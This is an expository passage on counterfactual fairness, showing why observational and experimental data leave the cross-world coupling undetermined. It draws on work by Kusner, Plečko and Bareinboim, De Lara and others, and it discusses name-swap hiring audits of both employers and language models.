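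$$P(a, x, \hat{y}) = P(a)\,P(x \mid a)\,P(\hat{y} \mid a, x),$$

and the intervention do(A = 1) deletes the first factor and puts a = 1 into the others:

$$P(x, \hat{y} \mid do(A = 1)) = P(x \mid A = 1)\,P(\hat{y} \mid A = 1, x).$$

An analyst can calculate both factors on the right from the records if the relevant combinations of values occur there. Any other intervention works the same way, by deleting the factors of the variables it sets.

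If the equation for X is X = f(A, U), a counterfactual about the applicant puts the same U into f twice, once with A = 1 and once with A = 0, and relates the two results. The records determine the distribution of f(1, U) and the distribution of f(0, U), but not their joint distribution. De Lara points out that infinitely many combinations of an equation and a distribution for U can generally represent the same conditional distribution. These combinations give the same predictions for records and experiments, so an analyst making such predictions may use whichever is convenient, but the choice can determine the answer to a counterfactual question.

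Experiments can test whether a decision is independent of A on average, meaning that P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) is the same for every a. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring only this and found it too weak, because it allows a decision to strongly harm half of the people on account of their group and favour the other half. The new admission rule shows the problem. It admits about 16% of applicants whichever group they are assigned to, so an experiment would find no average effect. If r = 1, no applicant's decision depends on their group. If r = 0, about 27% of applicants would have received the opposite decision in the other group. If r = −1, every applicant the school admits would have been rejected in the other group. An official who denies that harms and benefits are balancing out in this way may be right, but Kusner and colleagues observe that the denial is itself a counterfactual claim.

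### The startup's salaries

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give a pair of models that disagree about nearly everyone. A startup company has hired equal numbers of men and women and has to set their salaries. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let X be an employee's measured performance, and let the decision Ŷ be the salary, all in arbitrary units. In the first model,

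$$X = -A + U_1, \qquad \hat{Y} = A + X + U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent of each other and of A, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Women perform better than men by one unit on average. The executive who sets the salaries rewards performance but also has a subconscious bias, which adds one unit to a man's pay. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ŷ = $U_1 + U_2$. The two influences of gender cancel, each employee would have earned the same as a member of the other sex, and the salaries are counterfactually fair.

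Plečko and Bareinboim think it a fault in the criterion that it passes a company whose executive plainly favours men. That complaint would stand even if everyone knew the true equations. Their second model raises the question of how anyone could know them. It leaves the salary equation alone and changes the one for performance:

$$X = -A + (-1)^A U_1.$$

For women the factor $(-1)^A$ is 1 and nothing changes. For men it is −1, which reverses the sign of $U_1$'s contribution. The normal distribution is symmetric about zero, so the men's performance has the same distribution as before and the company's records would look the same. The graph is also unchanged. But a woman's salary is now $U_1 + U_2$, whereas as a man she would have earned $-U_1 + U_2$, a difference of $-2U_1$.

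A woman with $U_1$ = 1 and $U_2$ = 0 has a performance of 1 and a salary of 1. Under the first model, her performance as a man would have been 0, and the executive's bias would have raised the salary back to 1. Under the second, her performance as a man would have been −2 and her salary −1. Salaries in the second model are fair only to people whose $U_1$ is exactly zero, and there are practically none. The two models are the extremes of the admissions family in another setting, since the correlation between an employee's performance as a woman and as a man is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

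Plečko and Bareinboim's Proposition 4 gives the general result. Suppose the true model is Markovian, the analyst knows the whole graph, and at least one feature lies on a path from A to the decision. Then observational data cannot identify the effect of A on the decision, either for an individual or on average among people who share the same A and X. The stricter version of counterfactual fairness requires the individual effect to be zero, and the probabilistic version requires the average effect to be zero. The proposition mentions only observational data, but experiments would not help, because the graph and the observational data already determine the outcome of every ordinary experiment on a Markovian model.

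In a companion theorem, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for graphs of a standard form, the effect of A is identifiable for the whole population, for the members of one group, and for people who share features that A does not influence. Except in trivial cases where the relevant arrows are missing, it is not identifiable once the description of the people includes a feature that A does influence, or the decision itself. In the applicant's example, the average score that members of group 1 would have had in group 0 is 50 in every model of the family, because deviations above and below the group 1 mean cancel out. But among members who scored 55, as she did, the average is 50 + 15r, which depends on the unknown correlation r.

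In Plečko and Bareinboim's view, supplying a full structural causal model would require knowledge of decision-makers' minds, or access to companies' internal systems and secrets. Such access would help an auditor who did not know how the executive decides on a salary, but not the law-school applicant, because the school's rule is already public and can be stated in one sentence. The missing equation in the applicant's case describes how group membership affects a test score, which no company's files would show.

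### How often experiments determine counterfactuals

These examples use particular equations, but the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, a result about randomly drawn models, shows that experiments normally leave some counterfactuals undetermined. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem formally in terms of collapse. The counterfactual level collapses to the experimental level for a true model if every model that matches it on the results of all experiments also matches it on every counterfactual. Enough experiments would then determine every counterfactual. The theorem states that the set of true models for which this happens has measure zero.

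Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line on a sheet of paper has no area, so its measure is zero, but it still contains points. Collapse "almost never" occurs in the sense that the cases where it does form a set of measure zero, but it is still possible.

Consider a yes-or-no admission decision, and suppose again that there are no hidden common causes. Each applicant is then one of four types: admitted in both groups, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1. A model's counterfactual content is the proportion of each type. These four proportions add up to 1, so the possible models fill a solid triangular pyramid with one type at each corner. An experiment measures only two numbers, the admission rate in each group. If the rates are 30% and 40%, the proportion admitted in both groups could be anything from zero to 30%. The rates determine all four proportions only when one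 rate is 0% or 100%. For instance, if nobody is admitted in group 0, everyone admitted in group 1 must be of the type admitted only there. Models with such a rate lie along edges of the pyramid, so they take up none of its volume.

The theorem concerns whole levels. Where there is no collapse, at least one counterfactual quantity remains undetermined, but others may still be identifiable, such as the average score of 50 above. The theorem also does not describe how often collapse occurs in nature, because natural mechanisms are not drawn at random. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanism itself and can compute any counterfactual from it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the analyst has only data. A causal graph adds information, and in the Markovian case it allows the analyst to compute the results of any experiment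 from observational data. Even experimental data and the graph together still leave some counterfactuals undetermined, as the applicant's case and Proposition 4 both show.

Another weakness of measure zero is that it depends on the choice of measure. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) avoid this choice by using topology, the mathematics of closeness. They prove that collapse happens only in a meager set of models, the topological counterpart of a negligible set. The result holds even if the analyst knows the time order of all the variables.

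In their topology, the open sets correspond to the statistically verifiable hypotheses, which roughly means that if such a hypothesis is true, enough data will confirm it with as small a risk of error as one likes. Because the set of collapsing models is meager, data could never verify that the true model is one of them. Any assumption strong enough to let an analyst infer counterfactuals in general from experimental results is therefore unverifiable too. An auditor who adds an assumption to fix r still has this problem, because the data cannot confirm the assumption, although they might refute it.

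Ibeling and Icard illustrate counterfactuals with two fair coins, an example from earlier work that also applies to admissions. The first coin determines the applicant's group. If the second lands heads, the school admits the applicant if they are in group 1 and rejects them if they are in group 0. If it lands tails, the rule is reversed. Changing any applicant's group would therefore reverse the decision. Yet half of the applicants in each group get in, and an experimenter who assigned the groups would find the same, so the group would appear to make no difference. A school that admitted people on the second coin alone would produce identical results. By the criterion of counterfactual fairness, the first school is as unfair as possible and the second is perfectly fair, but the same graph covers both if an arrow permits an influence without requiring one.

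The same problem arises in image editing. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) study software that alters a photograph to show, for example, how a face would look if the person were older. They prove that a collection of labelled images almost never determines the answer, even when the causal relations between features such as age and grey hair are known. Software can still produce a convincing picture of the older face, but the picture may be wrong.

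### The coupling as the only open choice

The theorems so far establish that something remains open after all the experiments are in, without describing what it is. De Lara gives a complete description for Markovian models, and introduces it with an imaginary drug trial. Patients receive a random dose t between 0 and 10. Their health afterwards follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean

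$$m(t) = 10 \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{14}\right),$$

which rises up to a dose of 7 and then declines. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves average health from about 7.8 to about 9.7. A patient called Alice received a dose of 4 and ended up with a health of 5, well below average. What would a dose of 6 have done for her?

De Lara sets out three models that agree fully with the trial. In the first, health is Y = m(T) + U, where T is the dose and U is a normal background variable. Alice's health is about 2.8 below the average for her dose, and it would also have been 2.8 below the average at the other dose, or about 6.9. The second model has Y = m(T) + U for doses below 5 and Y = m(T) − U for doses above 5, so patients who do badly on low doses do well on high ones. Alice's health at the other dose would then have been about 12.6. The third model replaces U with a random curve for each patient,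 which gives that patient's health at every dose. The curve's heights at two doses are more strongly correlated when the doses are closer together, and the correlation for doses of 4 and 6 is about 0.61. In this model, Alice's health at the other dose is uncertain, with a mean of about 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

The models also differ over how many patients the higher dose would harm. In the first it harms nobody, since every patient gains the same 1.9. In the second, about 17% of patients would be worse off on a dose of 6 than on a dose of 4, and in the third about 1.5%. A doctor deciding whether it is safe to raise everyone's dose would want to know which figure is right, but the trial cannot show this however many patients take part.

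The three models differ only in their couplings, and De Lara proves that this holds in general. De Lara defines a counterfactual model as a graph, the distribution of the records, and a coupling for each variable. The coupling is a joint distribution of the values the variable would take for one person under every possible setting of its direct causes. Apart from a technical condition, the only restriction is that the distribution for each single setting must be the one already known from the records. Every Markovian structural causal model yields exactly one counterfactual model, and every counterfactual model comes from at least one structural causal model. Two structural causal models agree on all counterfactuals if and only if they yield the same counterfactual model. So once the graph and the records are given, the counterfactual world depends only on the choice of couplings.

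This freedom is limited, because the analyst must choose a coupling for each variable separately. Suppose race influences the entrance exam score and the grade-point average through two equations with independent background variables. The analyst could choose a correlation for each, but could not let a student's luck in the exam carry over to her counterfactual grades. The choices must also be consistent when A has more than two values. With three groups, the analyst cannot reverse standings between every pair, because reversing an order twice restores it.

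De Lara warns that structural equations are a poor tool for making this choice, because it is hard to see from a formula which coupling it contains. Suppose an analyst dislikes the first model's answer about Alice and tries to change it by doubling m(T). The new model predicts different average health at every dose, so it no longer fits the trial. Yet it still gives each patient the same distance from the average at every dose, so the coupling, which the trial left open, is unchanged. Changing the average of U fails in the same way.

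When U is symmetric about zero, two similar-looking changes to the admissions equation X = 50 − 10A + U can affect the applicant's counterfactual score differently, even though neither changes the records or any experimental result. If the equation becomes X = 50 − 10A − U, her U is −15 instead of 15, but her counterfactual score is still 65 because the change only renames U. If the minus sign applies only to group 1, her counterfactual score drops to 35.

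De Lara's representation keeps the coupling separate from everything the data determine, so an analyst can change one without changing the other. De Lara also objects to the habit, in published work on counterfactuals, of adopting a convenient form of equation "without loss of generality". The phrase is accurate for predicting records and experiments, but a good deal of generality may be lost for counterfactuals. An equation that simply adds its background variable fixes the coupling completely, though it may look like a neutral default. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 model of the law-school data has this form, and so corresponds to r = 1.

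## What observational data can refute

Observational data can refute many parts of a causal model other than the coupling. An auditor who adopts the equation X = 50 − 10A + U also assumes a graph, a relation between the two groups' score distributions, and a background variable U that does not depend on the group.

### Independences, distributions and residuals

In a graph without hidden variables, every missing arrow implies an independence that data can contradict. Suppose a school claims to decide by test score alone, so the graph is A → X → Ŷ, where A is the applicant's group, X is the score and Ŷ is the decision, with no arrow from A to Ŷ. Applicants with the same score must then have the same chance of admission whatever their group. If the school admitted 70% of group 0 applicants who scored 58 but only 40% of group 1 applicants with that score, and there are too many applicants for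 chance to explain the gap, the graph is wrong. Either the group influences the decision other than through the score, or the graph omits a common cause.

Graphs with fewer arrows are easier to refute because they imply more independences, according to *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual of a program that lists these independences. A large graph can imply tens of thousands, but most follow from a few others. In one example from *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024), 11 tests are enough to check all 35,787 independences that a graph implies. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies none. The graph for the school's later rule, which uses both group and score, has all these arrows, so no records of its three variables could refute it.

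Data can also refute a model's assumed distributions, separately from its graph. The Level 2 model of the law-school data gives the LSAT score a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Differences in students' knowledge can only add to that variance, so within each combination of race and sex, the variance must be at least as large as the mean. If one group averaged 36 points with a standard deviation of 5, its variance would be 25 and the model would be wrong, though its graph might still be right.

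An additive-error model also requires its residuals, the differences between actual scores and the scores it predicts from the protected attribute, to have the same distribution in every group. Equal average residuals are not enough, since fitting a regression produces those almost automatically. If the applicant's school found that the standard deviation of scores was 10 in group 0 and 14 in group 1, the equation X = 50 − 10A + U would fail, because U would be more spread out in group 1.

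Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, ran a test of this kind on the law-school data. They divided the students into four groups by race and sex, ranked all the residuals of a Level 3 model together, and compared the groups' average ranks. If the residuals had the same distribution in all four groups, differences as large as those they found would have a probability of 0.013 for the GPA and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the LSAT. The additive model is therefore untenable, at least as they fitted it. The knowledge variable they inferred from a Level 2 model passed the test, with a probability of 0.95, but this is weaker evidence because distributions can differ even when their average ranks are equal.

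Background variables can also depend on A because of how people got into the records. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, assume that sex at birth is independent of all background variables in the whole population. For this to hold within a dataset too, changing sex from female to male would have to multiply everyone's chance of being included by the same factor. The Adult dataset of census records, a standard test case in fairness research, includes women at a little under half the rate of men, so that factor would be about 2.1. But the compilers took everyone in the census who met fixed conditions, such as working a positive number of hours. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible. Therefore, no model whose background variables are independent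 of sex can give the right counterfactuals for these people. Fawkes and colleagues warn that passing this check is no evidence in a model's favour. They also decline to assume that race is independent of background variables in the population, since family wealth and neighbourhood differ by race from birth.

### Several graphs for the same records

Even when a graph passes every test, other graphs may pass the same tests. The chains A → X → Ŷ and A ← X ← Ŷ and the fork A ← X → Ŷ all imply only that A and Ŷ are independent among people with the same X. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives Pearl's general rule that reversing arrows leaves the independences unchanged as long as it neither creates nor destroys a place where arrows from two unconnected variables meet.

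Background knowledge rules out some of the alternatives, since a test score cannot influence an applicant's race, but it does not always settle the direction of an arrow. This matters because a Level 1 predictor may use only features that A does not influence. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore sort features into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which descend from A in only some of the graphs that fit. They prove that if nothing in the graph influences A, a modeller can build a fair predictor despite the remaining ambiguity. Their proof assumes no hidden common causes and no selection of the kind found in the Adult data.

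In practice, different algorithms for inferring graphs from data may not even identify the same graphs as fitting. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three such algorithms on the Adult data. Their graphs differ in the number and direction of arrows and in the paths from race and sex to salary, and one algorithm leaves many of those paths unresolved. If an algorithm finds no path from race to salary, that does not show that race has no influence on salary.

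Hidden common causes weaken the tests without abolishing them. In the Berkeley case, the condition that Bhadane and colleagues derived for a committee that ignores sex is, for every department d,

$$P(X = d, \hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1) + P(X = d, \hat{Y} = 0 \mid A = 0) \le 1,$$

and the same inequality with the sexes exchanged. If the committee ignores sex, each applicant would get a fixed answer from department d, either admission or rejection. The women who applied there and got in all belong to the first kind, and the men who applied there and were turned down all belong to the second. The proportions of the two kinds add up to 1 and, if sex is independent of the background variables, are the same for both sexes. So if 60% of all women had applied to one department and been admitted, and 60% of all men had applied to it and been rejected, the committee could not have been ignoring sex. Applicants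 who are spread over many departments will hardly ever violate the inequality, which makes it a weak test.

Bhadane and colleagues also compare three definitions of ignoring sex: the graph has no arrow from sex to admission, an experiment that set sex and department would find no effect of sex, or no individual's result would change. The experimental definition is weaker than the other two because it allows effects on individuals to cancel out. But all three permit exactly the same records, so an auditor cannot use observational data to show that the weaker one holds and the stronger ones fail.

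### Demographic parity as a test

Demographic parity requires a predictor to give every group the same distribution of decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = a').$$

For a yes-or-no decision this means equal rates of favourable decisions. Anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can check it.

Lemma 2 of the original paper connects the two criteria. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine every background variable it uses, and any recorded variables it uses are independent of A given those background variables. In the applicant's model, U = X − 50 + 10A, so the school can compute U exactly. The model assumes that U is independent of A, so U has the same distribution in both groups, and so does any prediction g(U). Kusner and colleagues point out that records can falsify this implication of the model.

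Rosenblatt and Witter's Level 3 model implies that its predictions have the same distribution in all four groups. If they did, the probability of differences as large as those found would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. This result refutes the model as a whole but doesn't show which part is wrong. If the errors do not simply add to the effect of race, the predictor is probably unfair. But the equations could be right and the errors associated with race, for instance through family wealth. The predictor would then be a function of background variables only, so it would be fair by Lemma 1 despite failing parity.

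Lemma 2 does not apply if the analyst can only estimate the background variables. Suppose that knowledge, K, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and that a score measures K with an error variance of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The best estimate of K is half the score in group 0 and a quarter of it in group 1, because the score is less reliable in group 1. These estimates have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.5. A school that admitted everyone with an estimate of at least 1 would admit about 8% of group 0 and 2% of group 1, even though knowledge has the same distribution in both groups and the model is correct.

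When a fairness criterion implies parity, unequal rates show that the criterion was violated. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the original criterion requires parity in the Berkeley case. Their proof holds even if hidden factors influence both department and admission, provided that none of them is associated with sex. Under that assumption, the unequal admission rates refute the claim that Berkeley's admissions met the original criterion, but not the claim that they met the path-specific version.

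### Are the two criteria equivalent?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically the same. To show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, they average the counterfactual criterion over all members of a group and use the fact that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute A. Silva accepts this derivation for the simplest graphs but shows that it fails for others. For example, a predictor that uses the mother's race can be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race and still favour one group. Fawkes and colleagues add that selection can also break the link between the two criteria.

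The other half of the argument starts from any predictor that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define a person's background variable u to be that predictor's output, and define a new predictor that returns u. Since u has the same distribution in every group and the new predictor does not take A as an input, they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva's objection is that calling a number a background variable does not make it one. The applicant's score of 55 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of her group. The school can write "U = 1.5" in her file, and such standardised scores will have the same distribution in both groups, but whether she would also have stood at 1.5 in the other group is the very question in dispute. Silva's counterexample uses this predictor,

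$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the person's group. In the earlier family of models, this predictor satisfies parity for every correlation r, but it is certain to give her the same 1.5 in the other group only if r = 1.

An even smaller example is a school's yes-or-no admission decision. Suppose the school admits 40% of each group and the background variables are independent of A. Parity then holds exactly, and all three of the following worlds fit the records.

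| Admitted in both groups | Admitted in neither | Admitted only in group 0 | Admitted only in group 1 | Decision depends on group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16% | 36% | 24% | 24% | 48% |
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Only the world in the top row is counterfactually fair. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) find that in this type of case, exactly one of the infinitely many models that fit is fair. They also prove that independences alone do not limit how many people's decisions depend on the group. The 80% limit here comes from the admission rate, and if that rate were 50%, the limit would be 100%.

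Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they work in a setting where they "can build a causal model of our choice", and that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else specifies the model. Their theorem therefore shows that every predictor satisfying parity is fair in some possible world. This does not help the applicant, because a critic can usually choose another world in which the same predictor is unfair. Their own experiment also suggests that parity leaves the ranking of individuals largely undetermined. The Level 2 predictor and two simple benchmarks all passed their parity test, yet Level 2 ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the benchmarks. Some later work nevertheless treats the equivalence of parity and counterfactual fairness as an established result, for example *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions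 Distributions* (2025).

Silva describes conditions under which parity is enough. If we know the equation is X = A + ε, with ε independent of A and the same in both worlds, then any linear predictor that satisfies parity must be a function of ε and is therefore fair. Both the equation and the restriction to linear predictors are necessary. Even if the applicant's school knows that r = 1, it could use a nonlinear rule that admits the top 16% of group 0 and the bottom 16% of group 1. Parity would hold, but every admitted applicant would have been rejected in the other group.

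*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) obtains a different equivalence by changing what stays fixed across worlds. The method recovers one variable, V, from a person's features and group, keeps it fixed, and draws all other noise afresh in the counterfactual world (the paper's example is a neighbour who distracts a student from homework). Counterfactual fairness then reduces to parity among people with the same V, which an analyst can check. But drawing fresh noise is a choice of coupling, an assumption about how noise in the two worlds is related, and the records do not support it over the alternatives.

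### Group criteria in known causal contexts

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show that when the causal graph is known, the measurable criterion that corresponds to counterfactual fairness depends on how A and Y came to be associated in the data. Besides parity, they consider equalized odds, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups among people with the same outcome Y, and calibration, which requires equal rates of the outcome across groups among people with the same prediction.

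| Source of the association | Example | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether a crime is prosecuted, but not whether a person commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Illness and social status both affect who has a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Financial records and group both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

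A fair predictor in their framework uses only the part of X that A does not influence, and the graph determines which independences that part must satisfy. In the laboratory example, ill people and well-off people are both more likely to be tested, so illness and status are associated among those tested even if they are unrelated in the population. A fair predictor's predictions will then differ between status groups overall, but not among people who are equally ill, which is what equalized odds requires.

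Anthis and Veitch checked this on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute and artificially introduced biases. In each context, their fair predictor missed the corresponding criterion by at most 0.004 and the other two by 0.08 to 0.82. But they had built the data to fit the contexts, and they tested only whether a fair predictor meets the criterion. An auditor needs to know the converse, that a predictor meeting the criterion is fair.

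The converse requires assumptions that the auditor must take on trust. The graph must be correct, and A must not share a hidden cause with the features or the outcome. The association between A and Y must also be "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, only the part of X that A does not influence carries information about Y. That part may be empty. Fawkes and Evans prove that if all features are discrete and descend from A, then in almost all models any fair predictor based on those features gives everyone the same prediction.

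The equivalence also depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from influences that cancel out exactly. This is often reasonable for natural processes, where exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. But Anthis and Veitch propose using existing tools for enforcing group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness, and a tool that trains a predictor until the gap between groups disappears may do so by creating such a cancellation. Fawkes and colleagues likewise mention policy decisions as a setting where effects may balance by design. If the auditor has identified the context correctly, a gap is therefore good evidence of unfairness, but the absence of a gap is much weaker evidence of fairness when someone tuned the predictor to remove it.

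## What experiments can and cannot settle

The rejected applicant's complaint raises two questions. Would the school have treated the same file differently if it had listed her as a member of group 0, and what would her file have contained had she belonged to group 0 all along? An experimenter can answer the first by changing the group on the file and observing what the school does. To answer the second, the experimenter would have to give the same person another upbringing, with different schools and teachers. When A influences X, counterfactual fairness depends on both answers.

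### Résumés with swapped names

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran an experiment on the first question in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers and sorted them into higher and lower quality. To choose the names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not associate with the expected race.

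Most employers received four résumés, two of each quality. The researchers randomly chose which résumé of each quality got a Black-sounding name and which got a White-sounding one. They then counted callbacks, meaning invitations to interview. Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% led to a callback, against 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Having a White-sounding name thus raised the callback rate by 3.2 percentage points, which was about the same effect as eight more years of work experience. Higher résumé quality raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a rise that could be due to chance.

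Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap. This is a large advantage over records of real hiring, where employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. They acknowledge that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that a name only suggests race (whether it can stand for race at all is a separate dispute).

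The experiment also measures only an average reaction. No employer saw the same résumé under both names, so nobody knows how often the name changed a decision. It could be anywhere from 3.2% of decisions, if employers never favoured a Black-sounding name, to 16.1%, the sum of the two callback rates, if every callback would have been lost under the other name. The researchers compared callbacks within each advertisement and found that about 8.4% of employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured those with Black-sounding names. But the résumés sent to one employer also differed in content, so some of those employers may have preferred the better résumé.

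### Rerunning software

A computer program can judge the same résumé twice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to audit 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched fictitious candidates to 6,006 real job postings and made 24,024 pairs of profiles identical except for the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go on to a telephone interview. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the same input should always produce the same answer.

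The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues present this reversal as their main result, but their counts of the pairs that received different decisions bear more directly on counterfactual fairness. Five of the models illustrate the range of these counts.

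| Model | Gap in favour of White names (points) | "Yes" only with the White name | "Yes" only with the Black name | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

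GPT-5.4-mini has no significant average gap between Black and White names, yet changing the name changed its decision in 7.4% of pairs, more often than for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap in favour of Black names but the smallest share of changed decisions. An auditor looking only at averages would pass GPT-5.4-mini and fail Gemma-4-31B, even though Gemma-4-31B gives more candidates the same decision under both names. GPT-oss-120b called back only about 13% of candidates, and more than two fifths of its callbacks for White names became rejections under the paired Black name. Comparing the decisions in each pair shows harms and benefits that cancel out on average, which an experiment on human employers could not have revealed.

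When an auditor swaps the name on a file, the decision can change for reasons other than race. Names differ in other ways, such as how common they are or what age they suggest, so a model might change its answer even between two White names. An auditor can measure these other effects by swapping names within a race, and can check that the software is deterministic by running the same file twice.

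The results also hold only for the inputs tried. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and White candidates when it used coded language about cultural fit. The format of the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and whether the model rated or ranked applications mattered about as much as the demographic differences.

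Suppose the law school used simpler software that takes only a group, 0 or 1, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100. An auditor could run all 202 possible files and know exactly how the school treats each one. The auditor would still not know which of the 101 files for group 0 would have been the applicant's had she belonged to that group. The relevant run depends on the score she would have had, which might be 65 or 50. Rerunning the software shows how it responds directly to A, but not how A affects X.

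The philosopher Lily Hu illustrates the same problem with Jamal, a Black student in his third year of high school with a grade average of 3.7. In a passage that Jessica Hullman quotes in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Hu asks who Jamal's White counterpart, Greg, would be. One Greg attends the same school and has the same 3.7, as in a résumé audit. Another attends the same school but has a 3.9, adjusted for the average gap between Black and White students there. A third attends a different school nearby and has a 3.82, adjusted for the nationwide gap. An employer's software would give a definite answer for each Greg, but running it doesn't show which Greg is the right one. Adding an average gap to Jamal's grade makes the same assumption as the additive equation for the applicant's score.

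### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Many cases lie between a name on a résumé and a whole upbringing. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general rule for sorting them. A distribution is realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it directly through some sequence of physical actions, whichever model with the given graph is true. Realizability differs from identifiability, because an analyst can sometimes calculate a quantity that nobody has sampled.

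The central assumption is that a unit, such as a patient or an applicant, can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it. An antidote may reverse the effect, but the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial amounts to a trial on a new patient whose background variables are unknown.

Within this limit, an experimenter can do more than run an ordinary randomised experiment. Ordinary randomisation replaces a person's own value of a variable, which affects everything downstream. Counterfactual randomisation leaves that value in place and changes only the value that one or more chosen downstream mechanisms receive.

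An experiment can collect some counterfactual data by recording what people intend to choose before a coin flip decides for them. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a user who wants to limit her time on a social media platform and decides each evening whether to log in by computer or by phone. The platform exploits her moods. She stays within her limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination and on 70% if she chooses at random. If she notes her inclination, randomises anyway, and learns which device works best for each inclination, she reaches 75%. These data are counterfactual because they link what she would have done to what happened when she did something else.

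The other way is to alter whatever carries the information. Suppose a city uses software to issue speeding tickets from video, and auditors suspect that it penalises red cars. Colour might also affect speed itself, if other drivers react to a red car. Randomly assigning car colours to drivers would mix the effect of colour on the software with its effect on speed. But the auditors can recolour the car in the footage, which changes the software's input without changing the driving. This works only if the edited pixels carry all the information the software receives about colour. Swapping the name on a résumé is the same type of experiment, and it works only if the name carries all the information the reader receives about the trait being tested.

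Raghavan and Bareinboim then ask which distributions an experimenter could sample from with the greatest possible powers, including the power to set every variable's value separately for each variable it directly affects. To apply their Corollary 3.7, one lists each quantity in the desired joint distribution and everything upstream that has to happen to produce it, along with the conditions under which each has to happen. The distribution is realizable, meaning that the experimenter could sample from it, if and only if no variable appears in the combined list under two different conditions.

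The rule can be applied to the admissions graph, where A influences X and both influence Ŷ.

| Joint distribution to sample | Variable needed under two conditions | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual group, and score in group 0 | none | yes |
| Actual group and score, and the decision on that same file marked as group 0 | none | yes |
| Actual group and score, and the decision had the person belonged to group 0 | score | no |
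| Score in group 0 and score in group 1 | score | no |

The definition of counterfactual fairness uses the distribution in the third row. To produce the decision the applicant would have received in group 0, the school must first receive the score she would have had in group 0. But the evidence about her includes her actual score, and the mechanism that produces scores can run only once for her. A name-swapping audit samples the distribution in the second row and avoids this conflict by keeping her actual score.

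A "yes" in the table assumes powers that nobody has over race, such as changing the group membership that every influence on a person's test score responds to. A "no" is stronger because it holds even with those powers. The first row also helps explain why the average score that members of group 1 would have had in group 0 is identifiable, while the same average among those who scored 55 is not. The first average depends only on a realizable distribution, while the second depends on the coupling.

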